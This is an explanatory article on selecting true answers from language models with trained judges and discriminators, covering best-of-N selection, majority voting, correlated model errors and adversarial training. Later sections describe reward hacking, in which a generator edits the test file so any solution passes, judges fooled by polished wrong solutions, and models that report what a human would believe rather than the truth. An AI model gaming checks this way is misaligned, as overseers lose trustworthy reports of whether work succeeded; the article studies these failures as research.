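# Selecting true answers from language models with trained discriminators

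## The task of selecting true answers with a learned judge

A large language model is a program trained on a great deal of text to predict how a text continues. It answers a question by generating a likely continuation piece by piece, choosing each piece partly at random, so a user who asks the same question a hundred times gets a hundred answers, which often disagree. One way to choose among them is to train a second model to score them, then return the answer with the highest score. The hope is that the second model recognises true answers more reliably than the first produces them. But it may have learned to recognise popular or well-written answers instead, and its success rate alone is often not enough to determine which it has learned.

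### From a question to one selected answer

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) describes the procedure for school arithmetic. A language model, the *generator*, writes N *candidates* for a question, each consisting of an answer and its working. A second trained model, the *judge*, reads the question and one candidate and returns a score, which in this paper is the probability that the candidate is correct. The system returns the candidate with the highest score. Cobbe and colleagues used 100 candidates per question. To train the judge, they had the generator write 100 solutions to each training problem and marked each solution right or wrong by its final answer.

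Most papers call this task *best-of-N selection*. Given a question x, candidates y₁ to y_N and a scoring function r, it returns the candidate with the highest score r(x, y).

The judge goes by several names. Cobbe and colleagues call theirs a verifier, and *V-STaR* (2024), a later paper on training verifiers, treats "outcome-supervised reward model" as another name for it. A *reward model*, in the broad sense, is any model that gives an answer a numerical score. The most common kind learns from preferences. A person sees two answers and marks the better one, and training fits the scores to a formula in which the probability that people prefer answer a to answer b is σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)). Here r(x, a) is the score for answer a to question x, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Because the formula uses only the difference between scores, adding the same amount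 to every score leaves the fit unchanged, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in their survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A score of 3.1 from such a model therefore means nothing by itself, and if all five candidate answers are false, the best of them still gets the highest score. A preference label also doesn't guarantee that the chosen answer is true. Lambert (2025), in a textbook also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, warns that the chosen answer is often merely better than the alternative shown.

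A *discriminator* is a judge trained in competition with a generator that changes its answers in response. Some discriminators learn to tell human-written text from generated text, and others learn to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, so the meaning of a score depends on which distinction the discriminator was trained to make.

A small example shows how the choice of selector matters. In a word problem collected by Cobbe and colleagues, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people. She bakes 4 × 24 = 96 cookies, so each person gets 96 ÷ 16 = 6. Suppose a generator produces the five candidates below (the candidates and their scores are invented).

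| Candidate | Working | Answer | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 × 12 = 48; 48 ÷ 16 = 3 | 3 | 0.41 |
| B | 4 × 24 = 96; 96 ÷ 16 = 6 | 6 | 0.83 |
| C | 4 dozen is 48; 48 ÷ 16 = 3 | 3 | 0.38 |
| D | 4 × 24 = 96; 96 ÷ 12 = 8 | 8 | 0.47 |
| E | 12 + 12 + 12 + 12 = 48; 48 ÷ 16 = 3 | 3 | 0.22 |

*Majority vote* ignores the working and returns the most frequent final answer, which here is 3. Best-of-N returns candidate B, whose answer of 6 is correct. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) describes a hybrid in which each candidate's vote is weighted by its score. The three candidates that answer 3 then total 0.41 + 0.38 + 0.22 = 1.01, against 0.83 for the single candidate that answers 6, so the hybrid also returns the wrong answer, even though the judge ranked the correct candidate first.

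Voting relies on the hypothesis, stated in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), that correct lines of reasoning, even when they differ, tend to agree on the final answer more than incorrect ones do. In the cookie example, however, three candidates agree on a wrong answer because they all misread a batch as one dozen.

### Coverage and selection accuracy

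No selector can return an answer that the generator never wrote. *Coverage* is the share of questions for which at least one candidate is correct, and it is the ceiling for every method of choosing. In programming the same quantity goes by the name pass@k, where k is the number of candidates. Brown and colleagues estimate it by drawing a larger pool of N candidates, counting the C correct ones, and computing the chance that a random k of them include at least one of the C:

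1 − (N − C choose k) / (N choose k).

They then average over questions. For Beth's cookies, with N = 5 candidates and C = 1 correct, a random pair includes the right answer with probability 1 − 6/10 = 0.4, and the full set of five always includes it.

*Selection accuracy* is the share of questions on which the selected candidate is correct. It can be far lower than coverage, the share of questions with at least one correct candidate. Suppose a generator answers a question correctly one time in ten but gives a particular wrong answer three times in ten, and every other answer is rarer. Fifty independent samples then contain a correct answer with probability 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5%, but a vote for the most frequent answer becomes more likely to return the wrong one as samples are added. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) call the difference between coverage and the vote's accuracy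 the identifiability gap. It consists of problems that the model can solve but for which the vote does not select the correct answer. Where a proof checker or a thorough set of software tests exists, a system can close the gap by checking every candidate. Elsewhere it has to choose an answer by frequency or a learned score, and a wrong answer can receive a high score.

Some papers, such as *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026), report selection accuracy only on "mixed" questions, those with at least one correct and at least one incorrect candidate. This figure can differ enough from accuracy over all questions to mislead. If 50 of 100 questions have only correct candidates, 10 have only incorrect ones, and 40 are mixed, a judge that chooses correctly on 24 of the mixed questions has a selection accuracy of 74% over all the questions,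 where the maximum is 90%, and 60% over the mixed ones. The narrower figure is more informative about the judge, because its choices can't affect the result on the other 60 questions.

### Why accuracy leaves the question open

Suppose the generator had interpreted the cookie problem correctly. Four of the five candidates would give 6, including the tidiest. A judge that checks the arithmetic would select 6, but so would one that has learned which answers the generator usually gives, or one that only favors a clean layout. On most benchmark questions, the true answer is also the most common one and is well written.

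Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, each with a correct candidate in the pool, and the most frequent answer is correct on 800 of them. A judge that has only learned to pick the most frequent answer scores 80%. A judge that tracks correctness imperfectly, and is right 80% of the time whether the true answer is popular or rare, also scores 80%. On the remaining 200 questions, the first judge gets none right and the second gets 160. These are *majority-wrong questions*, on which the most frequent answer is false though a correct candidate is present. Accuracy on them distinguishes the two judges even though their overall scores are equal.

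A judge can favor popular answers even though it usually scores one candidate at a time, without information about how often each answer was given. Judges usually start out as language models, which can estimate how likely a piece of text is, and answers that generators often give tend to look likely. If likely answers were mostly correct in the judge's training data, that estimate is an easy and fairly accurate basis for a score.

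Language models can also easily write polished solutions that are wrong. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) includes a solution that a strong judge accepted in which every step is right except the last, where 5 + 8 + 28 is given as 31 instead of 41. The style of the solution gives no sign of the mistake, so a judge has to do the addition to catch it.

### Whose consensus?

"Consensus" means the answer given most often, so the term is clear only when we specify whose answers are counted. The three candidates that gave Beth's guests 3 cookies each are matching samples from a single model. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, call a set of samples from one model an inner crowd and the pooled answers of different models an outer crowd. Agreement in an outer crowd is better evidence only to the extent that the models err independently, and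 models that learned from much the same text may not.

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer falsely because of a common misconception, such as the belief that cracking your knuckles a lot causes arthritis. Training a model to continue human writing favors these false answers because they are probable in the training text. Lin and colleagues call such an answer an imitative falsehood. Closer imitation of the training text makes imitative falsehoods more likely, unlike mistakes in multiplication.

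The labellers, meaning the people or models whose verdicts trained the judge, may also be wrong together, even if they are few and expert and reject what the public believes. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe an extreme case in which a model predicts what cameras will show, and some courses of action tamper with the cameras so that the footage looks fine whatever is really happening. A person who labels outcomes from the footage will call those outcomes good. Training on such labels can produce a model that reports what is going on, or one that reports what a human would infer from the observations. The follow-up post *Prizes for ELK proposals* calls the first direct translation and the second the human simulator. Removing the labellers' mistakes does not determine which of the two training produces because, according to the essay *ELK And The Problem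 Of Truthful AI*, if the questioner made no mistakes in the training answers, telling the truth and telling the questioner what he believes fit those answers equally well.

These kinds of agreement call for different remedies. Adding candidates from a second model may well break up the agreement on the misreading about cookies. It does little for the knuckle question if both models were trained on the same web pages, and nothing about an error in the judge's labels. A judge can also depart from one consensus by following another. If doctors labelled its training data, it may correctly overrule both the generator's majority and public opinion on the knuckle question, yet have learned only what those doctors think.

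### What "true" means in practice

Testing a judge requires a standard of truth that comes from neither the models nor the labellers. In practice, an answer counts as true when it agrees with one established by calculation, a proof checker, running the code, a reliable document or later events. Lin and colleagues apply a strict standard in which a claim must be literally true of the real world, so "Libras have friendly personalities" counts as false even if many astrologers accept it. They also provide a source for each question that supports the reference answers.

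The definition fails in several cases. Answer keys contain mistakes. Cobbe and colleagues estimate that fewer than 2% of their problems have serious errors, and one of the three sample problems printed in their paper appears to be among them. Tina buys 36 sodas for a party of six. Three people drink 3 each, two drink 4 each and one drinks 5, for a total of 22, so 14 are left. The printed solution mistakenly adds 3 to the number drunk and arrives at 11, so a judge that selected 14 would be marked wrong. Software tests can also reject a correct program.

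Checking only final answers also leaves the reasoning untested, and Cobbe and colleagues acknowledge that their labels count a solution as correct even if it reaches the right number through faulty reasoning. Lin and colleagues score evasive answers such as "No comment" as truthful because they assert nothing false. A selector that judged candidates only by truth in this sense could return the least informative one every time without being marked wrong, so Lin and colleagues also measure informativeness.

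Some questions have no answer key because they have no single right answer. Lambert's example is a request for a poem about an optimistic goldfish, where we can measure only preference. Many ambiguous or disputed claims fall between this case and arithmetic. For these, *Truthful AI* (2021) argues that somebody has to write clear standards of truthfulness and set up institutions to judge whether systems meet them. It also warns that political interests could capture the evaluation. Other questions have a true answer that nobody has established yet. A trustworthy judge would be most useful for these questions, but nobody can directly score its judgments on them.

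### Selecting an answer and rewarding a generator

A judge's score can also serve as the reward for training an answer generator with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, a reward function assigns it a number, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make highly rewarded outputs more probable.

Best-of-N selection leaves the generator unchanged. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a test collection for reward models, therefore classes it as a way of using more computation when answering, and Lambert notes that chat services often use related techniques in their more expensive "Pro" tiers. If the judge wrongly favours some kind of answer, this does harm only on questions where an answer of that kind is among the N candidates. A larger N makes such an answer more likely to appear, but selection does not train the generator to produce them.

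When a generator is trained on the judge's scores, each update makes high-scoring answers more common, including those that score high by mistake. The generator drifts towards answers that were rare or absent when the judge was trained. Liu and colleagues describe this as a shift of distribution, in which a judge can predict well on the answers it was trained on and badly on those that optimisation produces. The usual way to limit the drift is a penalty that grows as the generator moves away from its starting point. *Rejection sampling* falls between selecting answers with the judge and training the generator on its scores. As Lambert describes it, the judge picks the best candidates and the generator then trains on those.

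A judge that selects well among a fixed generator's answers may not work as a reward. Discriminators have to do both jobs, since their scores are used to train the generator and may also be used afterwards to select among its answers. Training changes the generator, so a discriminator's measured performance on early answers may not hold for those written at the end of training.

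## How often the majority answer is wrong

Majority voting only requires counting answers, and it does well on many benchmarks. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) reports that majority voting typically raises accuracy by 5–20% on arithmetic, commonsense and school science questions. A trained judge requires labels and computation, so it is worth using only if it beats the vote, which it can do only on questions where the most frequent answer is wrong.

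### The jury theorem

The case for voting goes back to the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The theorem assumes that each voter chooses between two options, is right with the same probability above one half, and errs independently of the others. The majority is then right more often than any single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the number of voters grows. With 25 voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right 84.6% of the time. If the 25 share one source of error, so that they are all right or all wrong together, the majority is right 60% of the time, the same as a single voter.

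A language model draws each answer to a question without seeing the others, so the samples for that question are independent. But the model's chance of being right varies from question to question. Suppose it is 90% on half the questions and 30% on the other half. A single sample is then right 60% of the time. A majority vote over 25 samples is almost always right on the first half but right less than 2% of the time on the second, so voting lowers accuracy from 60% to 51%.

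Whether the majority answer is right also depends on the number of possible answers. With two options, all wrong samples give the same answer, so the correct one needs more than half the votes to win. When the answer is a number, wrong samples can be split among many answers, so the correct answer can win with only 30% of the votes if every wrong answer gets less than 30%.

### Polling models on questions without a checker

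Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested voting on yes/no and true/false questions of the kind users can't easily check. They asked five open models, with 4 billion to 235 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), each question 25 times and pooled the 125 answers. One hundred questions were factual, 100 asked whether an everyday scenario makes sense, and 100 asked for forecasts of events that happened after the models' training data ended. The other 35 came from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions.

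They compared five rules for turning the answers into one:

- take the majority answer;
- take the answer given with the highest stated confidence;
- weight each vote by its stated confidence;
- weight each vote by how popular the model expects its answer to be;
- take the "surprisingly popular" answer, meaning the one that gets more votes than the respondents predicted.

The last rule, which Prelec, Seung and McCoy proposed in 2017, can overturn a majority. Suppose 80% of people think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and expect 95% of people to agree. The other 20% know that the capital is Harrisburg and expect 80% of people to answer Philadelphia. On average, people predict that 92% will answer Philadelphia, but only 80% do, so the rule selects Harrisburg. It works when a minority knows the truth and foresees the majority's mistake.

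None of the five rules consistently beat a single sample. On the forecasts, all of them stayed near 50%, the level of guessing. On the factual questions, voting raised one model from 74.0% to 79.9% and left a larger one at 80%. But with only 100 questions, the margin of error is eight or nine points either way, so the experiment could easily have missed a useful gain. The commonsense results are hard to explain. One model was right in 62.5% of its single samples but in only 38.9% of its majority votes, which would require close votes on many questions. Yet the majority answer changed on only 1.5% of questions in this set when the researchers altered the randomness of sampling.

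Choosing the answer that the surprisingly popular rule rejects was right on 80% of the questions from Humanity's Last Exam (28 of 35), and Denisov-Blanch and colleagues infer that the signal can point away from the truth. But the set is small, and the exam's makers kept questions that leading models of the time had got wrong. A model that gets a yes/no question wrong has chosen the false option, so any rule that goes against the models will do well on these questions. Each model's own majority answer was right on 9% to 29% of them, so choosing the opposite answer would have been right on 71% to 91%. The 80% figure is therefore evidence about how the exam's makers chose questions, and only weak evidence about the rule.

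A separate experiment tested whether models agree only because they know the same things. The researchers showed them 10,000 random strings of 32 characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D for each. No choice was correct, yet some pairs of models agreed more often than expected by chance, with correlations up to 0.35. Models can therefore agree without shared knowledge, though the experiment doesn't measure how much of their agreement on real questions arises that way.

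The better evidence that models make the same mistakes comes from MATH, a set of competition-style problems. On 53% of the problems that more than one model missed, the models gave the same wrong answer. Answers to these problems can be almost any number or expression, so independent mistakes would rarely match.

The same data are evidence against the paper's explanation that voting succeeds in mathematics because an external checker filters out wrong answers. A majority vote uses no checker, yet the most frequent answer was wrong on only 3.9% to 25.8% of MATH problems, depending on the model. Voting fails where a model's most probable answer is often false, whether or not a checker exists, though without a checker nobody notices the errors. The paper took a new title, *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, and its summary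 there more modestly proposes that agreement may be a warning that a question needs extra checking.

### Panels of different models

*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, July 2026) is much more favourable to voting, provided that the voters are different models. Liu had one model write 12 candidate solutions to each problem. A panel of three models from other developers then solved the problem once each, without seeing the candidates, and the system selected the candidate whose answer matched the most panel members' answers. Liu compared this panel with four trained judges, including two *process reward models*, which score each step of the working.

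On 500 MATH problems, the panel selected a correct answer 96.6% of the time and the trained judges 92.8% to 95.6%. A plain majority vote among the 12 candidates scored 95.2%, and three of the four trained judges scored below that. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, the panel scored 35.9% and the vote 33.3%. All four trained judges scored below the vote, though most of them were specialised for mathematics. The panel's lead over the best trained judge could be due to noise on both sets, but neither result favours using a trained judge.

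Liu attributes the panel's success to errors that coincide less often. An error correlation of 1 means two respondents fail on exactly the same questions, and 0 means their failures are unrelated. The average correlation was 0.68 between repeated samples of one model, 0.52 between models from the same family, and 0.47 between models from different families. Even 0.47 is far above the 0 implied by Condorcet's assumption of independence.

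What this does to a panel depends on whether the wrong answers also match. Liu gives a formula for the chance that all M members agree on one wrong answer:

s^M × ∏ ((1 − a)k + j) / (k + j), for j = 0 to M − 1, where k = 1/ρ − 1.

Here a is the members' average accuracy, ρ is the correlation between their errors, and s is the chance that a member who is wrong gives the most popular wrong answer. Four models that are each right 60% of the time would all be wrong on 0.4⁴, or 2.6%, of questions if their errors were independent, and on 18% if the correlation were 0.47. On yes/no questions s is 1, because there is only one wrong answer, so all four give the same wrong answer on that 18% of questions. If s is one half, all four give the most popular wrong answer in only one-sixteenth of those cases, or about 1% of all questions.

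This explains much of the conflict between the two papers. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues describe questions with two options as the most favourable setting for voting, but with two options, all models that answer wrongly give the same answer. Liu's panel had its best results on mathematics, where wrong answers can differ. It agreed unanimously on a wrong answer for 0.4% of the MATH problems, against 14.3% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test whose ten listed options make it easier for models to pick the same wrong answer.

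Some of the panel's advantage comes from having better solvers. On the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition, a direct vote by the panel and the generator got 70% right, while a vote among the generator's own candidates got 36.7%. To separate strength from diversity, Liu compared panels of different models with repeated samples of single models at the same average accuracy. Diversity added 12.5 to 16.7 percentage points on AIME 2024, or four to five problems, but changed accuracy by only −0.8 to 3.6 points on AIME 2025 and GPQA. Liu also acknowledges that when the members' abilities are very unequal, the panel's vote does not beat its strongest member.

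### When every answer agrees

Unanimous answers were more reliable on MATH than on GPQA. Liu's four models all agreed on 85% of the MATH problems, and their shared answer was right 99.5% of the time. On GPQA they all agreed on only 26 questions, and six of their shared answers didn't match the answer key. Liu inspected the six and found that two were grading mistakes. In another, the models gave an energy per mole where the key has the same quantity per gram. The other three look like real shared errors, such as a count of 2,500 revolutions in a particle accelerator where the key has 3,536.

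Unanimity is much less reliable when all the samples come from one small model. Wang, Wang and Yang drew eight answers to each multiple-choice medical question from Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, in *Unanimously Wrong* (October 2026). The table gives the share of questions on which all eight answers agreed, and how often the agreed answer was wrong.

| Benchmark | All eight agree | Unanimous answer wrong |
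|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 59% | 13.4% |
| MMLU-Pro, medicine | 59% | 17.7% |
| MedMCQA | 55% | 22.3% |
| MedXpertQA | 29% | 79.0% |

The system was not much better than guessing on the expert-level questions in MedXpertQA, yet it gave the same answer all eight times on more than a quarter of them. When all eight answers are the same, neither a selector that only counts answers nor a judge can pick a better one, but a judge could give the answer a low score.

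When the eight answers disagreed, the system retrieved medical documents, showed the model its earlier answers and asked again, for up to eight rounds. Answers agreed on this way were less reliable, with the error rate on MedQA rising from 13.4% for immediate agreement to 58.2% for agreement in the fourth round. This is partly because the questions that took longer were harder, but the model had also been instructed to converge.

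Wang and colleagues then tried to change the unanimous answers. They had the model write search queries for evidence against its own answer, retrieved documents with those queries, and asked for eight new answers with the documents in view. The majority answer changed in 14.0% to 26.5% of the cases where it had been wrong, depending on the benchmark, and in 3.3% to 5.5% of the cases where it had been correct. The retrieved documents caused these changes. Telling the model to play devil's advocate without documents changed none of the 746 unanimous votes on MedQA, and giving it irrelevant documents changed 1.0% of the wrong ones.

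Wrong votes change more often than correct ones, but this is less useful than the percentages suggest because correct votes are much more common. On MedQA, counter-evidence with a neutral instruction changed 12.0% of the 100 wrong votes and 3.6% of the 646 correct ones, which is 12 wrong votes and about 23 correct ones. Roughly two in three changes therefore replaced a correct answer, and 88 of the wrong votes did not change. The test can help to decide which answers a clinician should check, but it would be a poor way to replace answers. Two other models of the same size showed the same asymmetry, but one, Llama-3.1-8B, changed as many as 28.3% of its correct answers.

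### Voting on hard science questions

Average accuracy can also hide how often voting does harm. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, August 2026) measured the effect of voting on each GPQA Diamond question, using 64 samples from each of two models. Voting lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Yet average accuracy rose from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

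Voting can raise average accuracy even when it hurts on more questions than it helps, because the gains are larger than the losses. If 20% of samples are correct and 50% share one wrong answer, voting lowers the chance of a correct answer from 20% to almost zero. If 50% are correct and the wrong answers are scattered, voting raises that chance from 50% to nearly 100%.

Strong agreement was a poor guide to the right answer on these questions. Where at least three quarters of the samples agreed, the shared answer was right 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama, the latter barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Across different questions, Qwen put slightly more probability on its chosen letter when it was right, but among its answers to a single question, Bahuguna found no detectable difference in that probability between right and wrong ones. A judge that learned only to reproduce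 the generator's confidence would therefore be little help in choosing among answers to such questions.

These are small models, and Llama was close to guessing before any vote. Bahuguna cites another study that suggests stronger models have the same problem. GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered about nine in ten financial questions correctly, but they repeated 60% of their errors across most rewordings of the question. The two models also shared consistent errors 3.5 times as often as they would if their errors were independent.

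### The room above the vote

A judge choosing among the same candidates can improve on the vote's accuracy by at most the gap between that accuracy and coverage. Liu's pools of 12 candidates allow a comparison across seven benchmarks. The figures are percentages of questions, and a dash means that Liu did not test the trained judges on that benchmark.

| Benchmark | Majority vote | Best trained judge | Panel of models | Coverage |
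|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 96.7 | – | 97.2 | 97.9 |
| MATH-500 | 95.2 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 98.6 |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad mathematics) | 65.4 | – | 72.6 | 79.1 |
| AIME 2024 | 36.7 | 56.7 | 56.7 | 56.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 33.3 | 36.7 | 40.0 | 43.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | 43.8 | – | 46.2 | 48.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | 33.3 | 32.3 | 35.9 | 53.0 |

On AIME 2024, the best trained judge closed the entire 20-point gap, which shows that a judge can find correct answers that the majority vote misses. But those 20 points are only six problems, and on AIME 2025 the same judge gained only one problem. On GPQA, the gap is almost as wide, and no selector closed much of it.

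A wide gap between coverage and majority-vote accuracy may also overstate how much a judge could gain. Bahuguna drew 64 samples per question from Qwen and found at least one correct answer on 188 of the 198 GPQA questions. That is a coverage of 95%, while the majority vote was right on 37%. But his version of the benchmark offered four options, and 64 random guesses among four options would almost always include the right one. A judge can't identify a lucky guess by its reasoning, so it would have to be able to answer the question itself. Liu's coverage of 53% on the same benchmark is probably a more realistic ceiling. Liu describes the grading as a match of option letters, but the answers quoted in the paper are free text, which is much harder to guess.

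Kallem (2026), in *Learning to Trust the Crowd*, describes a trained selector that chooses among answers from three small models based on their agreement, the apparent quality of their reasoning and each model's past accuracy. Its average accuracy over four benchmarks is 60.3%, against 52.2% for majority vote and 55.6% for the best single model. These numbers are hard to rely on because the paper contains errors. Kallem reports sampling 1,000 questions from TruthfulQA, which contains 817, and describes a case in which two of the three models are outvoted.

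Beating the vote is difficult because a judge can also overturn correct majorities. Of the 500 MATH problems, the vote gets 476 right and only 17 are majority-wrong. A judge that corrects half of the 17 but wrongly rejects 2% of the 476 scores slightly below the vote. This may be why three of Liu's four trained judges did worse than the vote. On GPQA, the vote gets 66 questions right and 39 are majority-wrong, so a judge that corrects half of the 39 could overturn more than a quarter of the correct majorities and still beat the vote.

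## What a discriminator learns from the labels it is given

Whether a discriminator learns to recognise correct answers that few candidates give depends first on its labels. These can record who wrote an answer, whether it is correct, or whether labellers approve of it. For each kind of label, a short calculation gives the score that a perfectly trained discriminator would assign. These scores differ on a question that many people get wrong.

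### Human answers against generated ones

Adversarial training began with *generative adversarial networks*, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. One network generates examples, a second learns to tell them from real ones, and the first trains to fool the second. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, apply the method to language models. Their discriminator D outputs a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that an answer came from a set of human demonstrations. Training adjusts D to maximise

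(average of log D(y) over human answers) + (average of log(1 − D(y)) over generated answers).

The generator's reward rises with D(y), and the two models train together.

To find the best possible D, consider one answer that people give with probability p_human and the generator gives with probability p_model. It contributes

p_human × log D + p_model × log(1 − D)

to the total. The slope of this expression in D is p_human/D − p_model/(1 − D), which is zero when

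D* = p_human / (p_human + p_model).

In the formula, the score depends only on how often people and the generator each give an answer, so the answer's truth affects the score only if it changes one of those frequencies.

Suppose 70% of people answer a question with a misconception and 30% with the truth. The table shows the best possible scores for three generators.

| Generator's answers | Score of the misconception | Score of the truth | Best-of-N returns |
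|---|---|---|---|
| 50% misconception, 50% truth | 0.58 | 0.375 | the misconception |
| 70% misconception, 30% truth | 0.50 | 0.50 | either |
| 85% misconception, 15% truth | 0.45 | 0.67 | the truth |

In the first row, the misconception scores 0.7/(0.7 + 0.5) = 0.58. In the last row, the true answer scores higher, but only because the generator gives it 15% of the time and people give it 30% of the time. A false answer that people gave twice as often as the generator did would also score 0.67. From the first row to the last, the generator becomes less truthful while selection goes from always wrong to always right, provided that both answers are among the candidates.

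A discriminator of this kind can therefore overturn the generator's majority answer when the generator makes a human error more often than people do, so it can seem to select for truth. But it favours the human error when the generator is more truthful than people are.

Training also removes the differences in score that selection relies on. If the discriminator keeps up with the generator, the generator's average score is 0.479 in the first row, 0.484 in the last and 0.5 in the middle row, where it states the misconception 70% of the time, as people do. An average of 0.5 is the highest it can reach, so training pushes it towards the human split. Once it gets there, every answer scores 0.5 and the discriminator can't be used to choose between them. Damani and colleagues show that, in general, using D as the reward amounts to minimising a measure of the distance between the human and generated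 distributions of answers. In practice training stops earlier, and a discriminator saved then is tuned to the difference between people's answers and those of one particular generator.

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) notes that a developer who has only good examples can train a "GAN-style discriminator" by comparing them with a model's own samples. This is attractive because nobody has to mark any answers. But the paper's main comparison showed that adding a second class of examples doesn't guarantee a better judge. On tasks with two labels, such as whether a program passes its tests, models trained to tell good from bad did about as well as models trained only to imitate good examples. Learning from comparisons had a clear advantage only on tasks where answers form a ranking, such as summaries of varying quality.

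*Adversarial Transformer Language Models for Contextual Commonsense Inference* (Colon-Hernandez, Lieberman and colleagues, 2023) uses an adversarially trained discriminator to score how plausible a statement is. For example, from a story in which a hockey team scores a final goal, the system should infer that the team can win the game. However, the score may not reflect plausibility, because under the formula a plausible statement gets a low score if the generator produces it more often than it occurs in the reference data.

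### Correct answers against incorrect ones

A correctness-trained discriminator can learn from generated candidates alone, as in the procedure of Cobbe and colleagues. Let q be the probability that a given candidate carries the label "correct". Each time the candidate appears in training, it contributes on average

q × log D + (1 − q) × log(1 − D),

and the same calculation as before gives D* = q. How often the generator writes the candidate multiplies both terms, so it drops out of the result. In the example, the truth scores 1 and the misconception 0 for all three generators.

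If labellers mark the answers instead of an answer key, q becomes the probability that a labeller approves an answer. When 70% of labellers believe the misconception and mark accordingly, the misconception scores 0.7 and the truth 0.3, again for all three generators. If labellers give preference labels instead and prefer the misconception in 70% of comparisons, the score formula for reward models puts it above the truth by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. A judge trained on either kind of label therefore selects the misconception every time both answers are present, although only 70% of labellers favour it.

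These optimal scores assume that the discriminator can tell every candidate apart. A real discriminator has to score answers to new questions using features it can recognise. If it can't distinguish the candidates in a group, its best score for all of them is the share of the group that is correct. Suppose it can recognise only whether an answer looks typical of the generator, and 80% of typical answers and 20% of unusual ones were correct in training. Its best scores are then 0.8 and 0.2, so it reproduces the majority vote even though all its labels were accurate.

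Correctness labels give a discriminator the right target, but it can still learn to favor typical answers. This shortcut adds little training loss unless the examples include many questions whose most common answer is wrong, because typical answers to those questions are often labeled "incorrect". Prover-verifier games also train the discriminator to judge correctness, but they change the candidates it must tell apart by training a generator to write convincing wrong answers.

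### Human corrections to faulty programs

Damani and colleagues tested whether generators learn correctness from a discriminator that distinguishes human from model output. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model a programming problem and a faulty program, and asked it to correct the program. The discriminator saw the problem, the faulty program and the correction, and learned to tell programmers' corrections from generated ones. In the full method, called VARL, the reward for a correction is the discriminator's score if the correction passes the unit tests (automatic checks of the program's output) and zero otherwise.

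Rewarding the generator for both passing unit tests and scoring well with the discriminator raised accuracy on 500 test programs from 50% to 65%. With the discriminator's score as the only reward, accuracy did not improve, but the corrections became small local edits like those that people make. With the unit tests alone, accuracy was about the same as with both rewards, but the generator tended to rewrite programs from scratch, even though it was instructed not to.

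The formula alone doesn't predict this result. If every human correction works, a faulty correction never appears among the human examples, and a perfect discriminator would give it a score of 0. It would also give 0 to a working program rewritten from scratch, because people don't correct programs that way. Finding the faulty ones among small edits requires working out what the program does, whereas the size of an edit is visible at once. Damani and colleagues similarly argue that localised changes are directly observable in the demonstrations, while correctness is only implicit. They also argue that if correctness had been easy to learn, the discriminator's score would have worked as a verifier and raised accuracy. But the experiment measured the generator after training, so it gives only indirect evidence of how well the discriminator would choose among candidates.

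A discriminator that scores resemblance to demonstrations can still help keep answers correct when the check is faulty. In Countdown-Code, a model combines three or four numbers to reach a target and returns two files, a solution and a test for it. The model is supposed to leave the test unchanged, but if it edits the test, any solution can pass. A generator rewarded only for passing learned to edit the test. When the discriminator's score was added to the reward, true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, close to that of a generator trained with a tamper-proof test. The generator trained with both rewards cheated in about 1% of its outputs, compared with more than 96% for one that first imitated the demonstrations and then trained on the faulty test alone. Training on the discriminator's score alone again brought no meaningful gain in accuracy.

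The discriminator can discourage cheating without recognising that it is wrong. The demonstrations came from o4-mini, an OpenAI model, and 10% of them cheated. If the generator cheats half the time, an optimal discriminator would give a cheating answer a score of 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5) = 0.17 and an honest one 0.64. Cheating gets the lower score because it is more common in the generator's answers than in the demonstrations. If the generator cheated only 5% of the time, the same formula would give 0.67 for cheating and 0.49 for honesty. The formula therefore predicts that the cheating rate would settle at 10%, but the measured rate stayed near 1%. One possible reason is that a generator that has almost stopped cheating produces few cheating answers to reward.

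What a discriminator learns also depends on the text it reads. When Damani and colleagues trained one on full stories, it relied heavily on their length, and the length of the generated stories rose and fell during training. Giving it short descriptions of each story's plot, style and tone instead made training more stable. The descriptions removed length as an easy cue, but researchers have to notice such a cue before they can remove it.

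### Expert answers that are always right

Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, report what looks like the opposite result. Their method, RARO, trains a generator using only expert answers and a discriminator, with no separate check of correctness, and accuracy improves considerably. They tested it on Countdown, here the task of combining four numbers to make 24, and on DeepMath, a varied set of mathematics problems. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

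| Training | Countdown (1.5 billion parameters) | DeepMath (7 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.0 | 44.2 |
| Best other method without a correctness check | 40.7 | 49.3 |
| RARO | 54.4 | 57.5 |
| Reinforcement learning with a correctness check | 57.7 | 66.2 |

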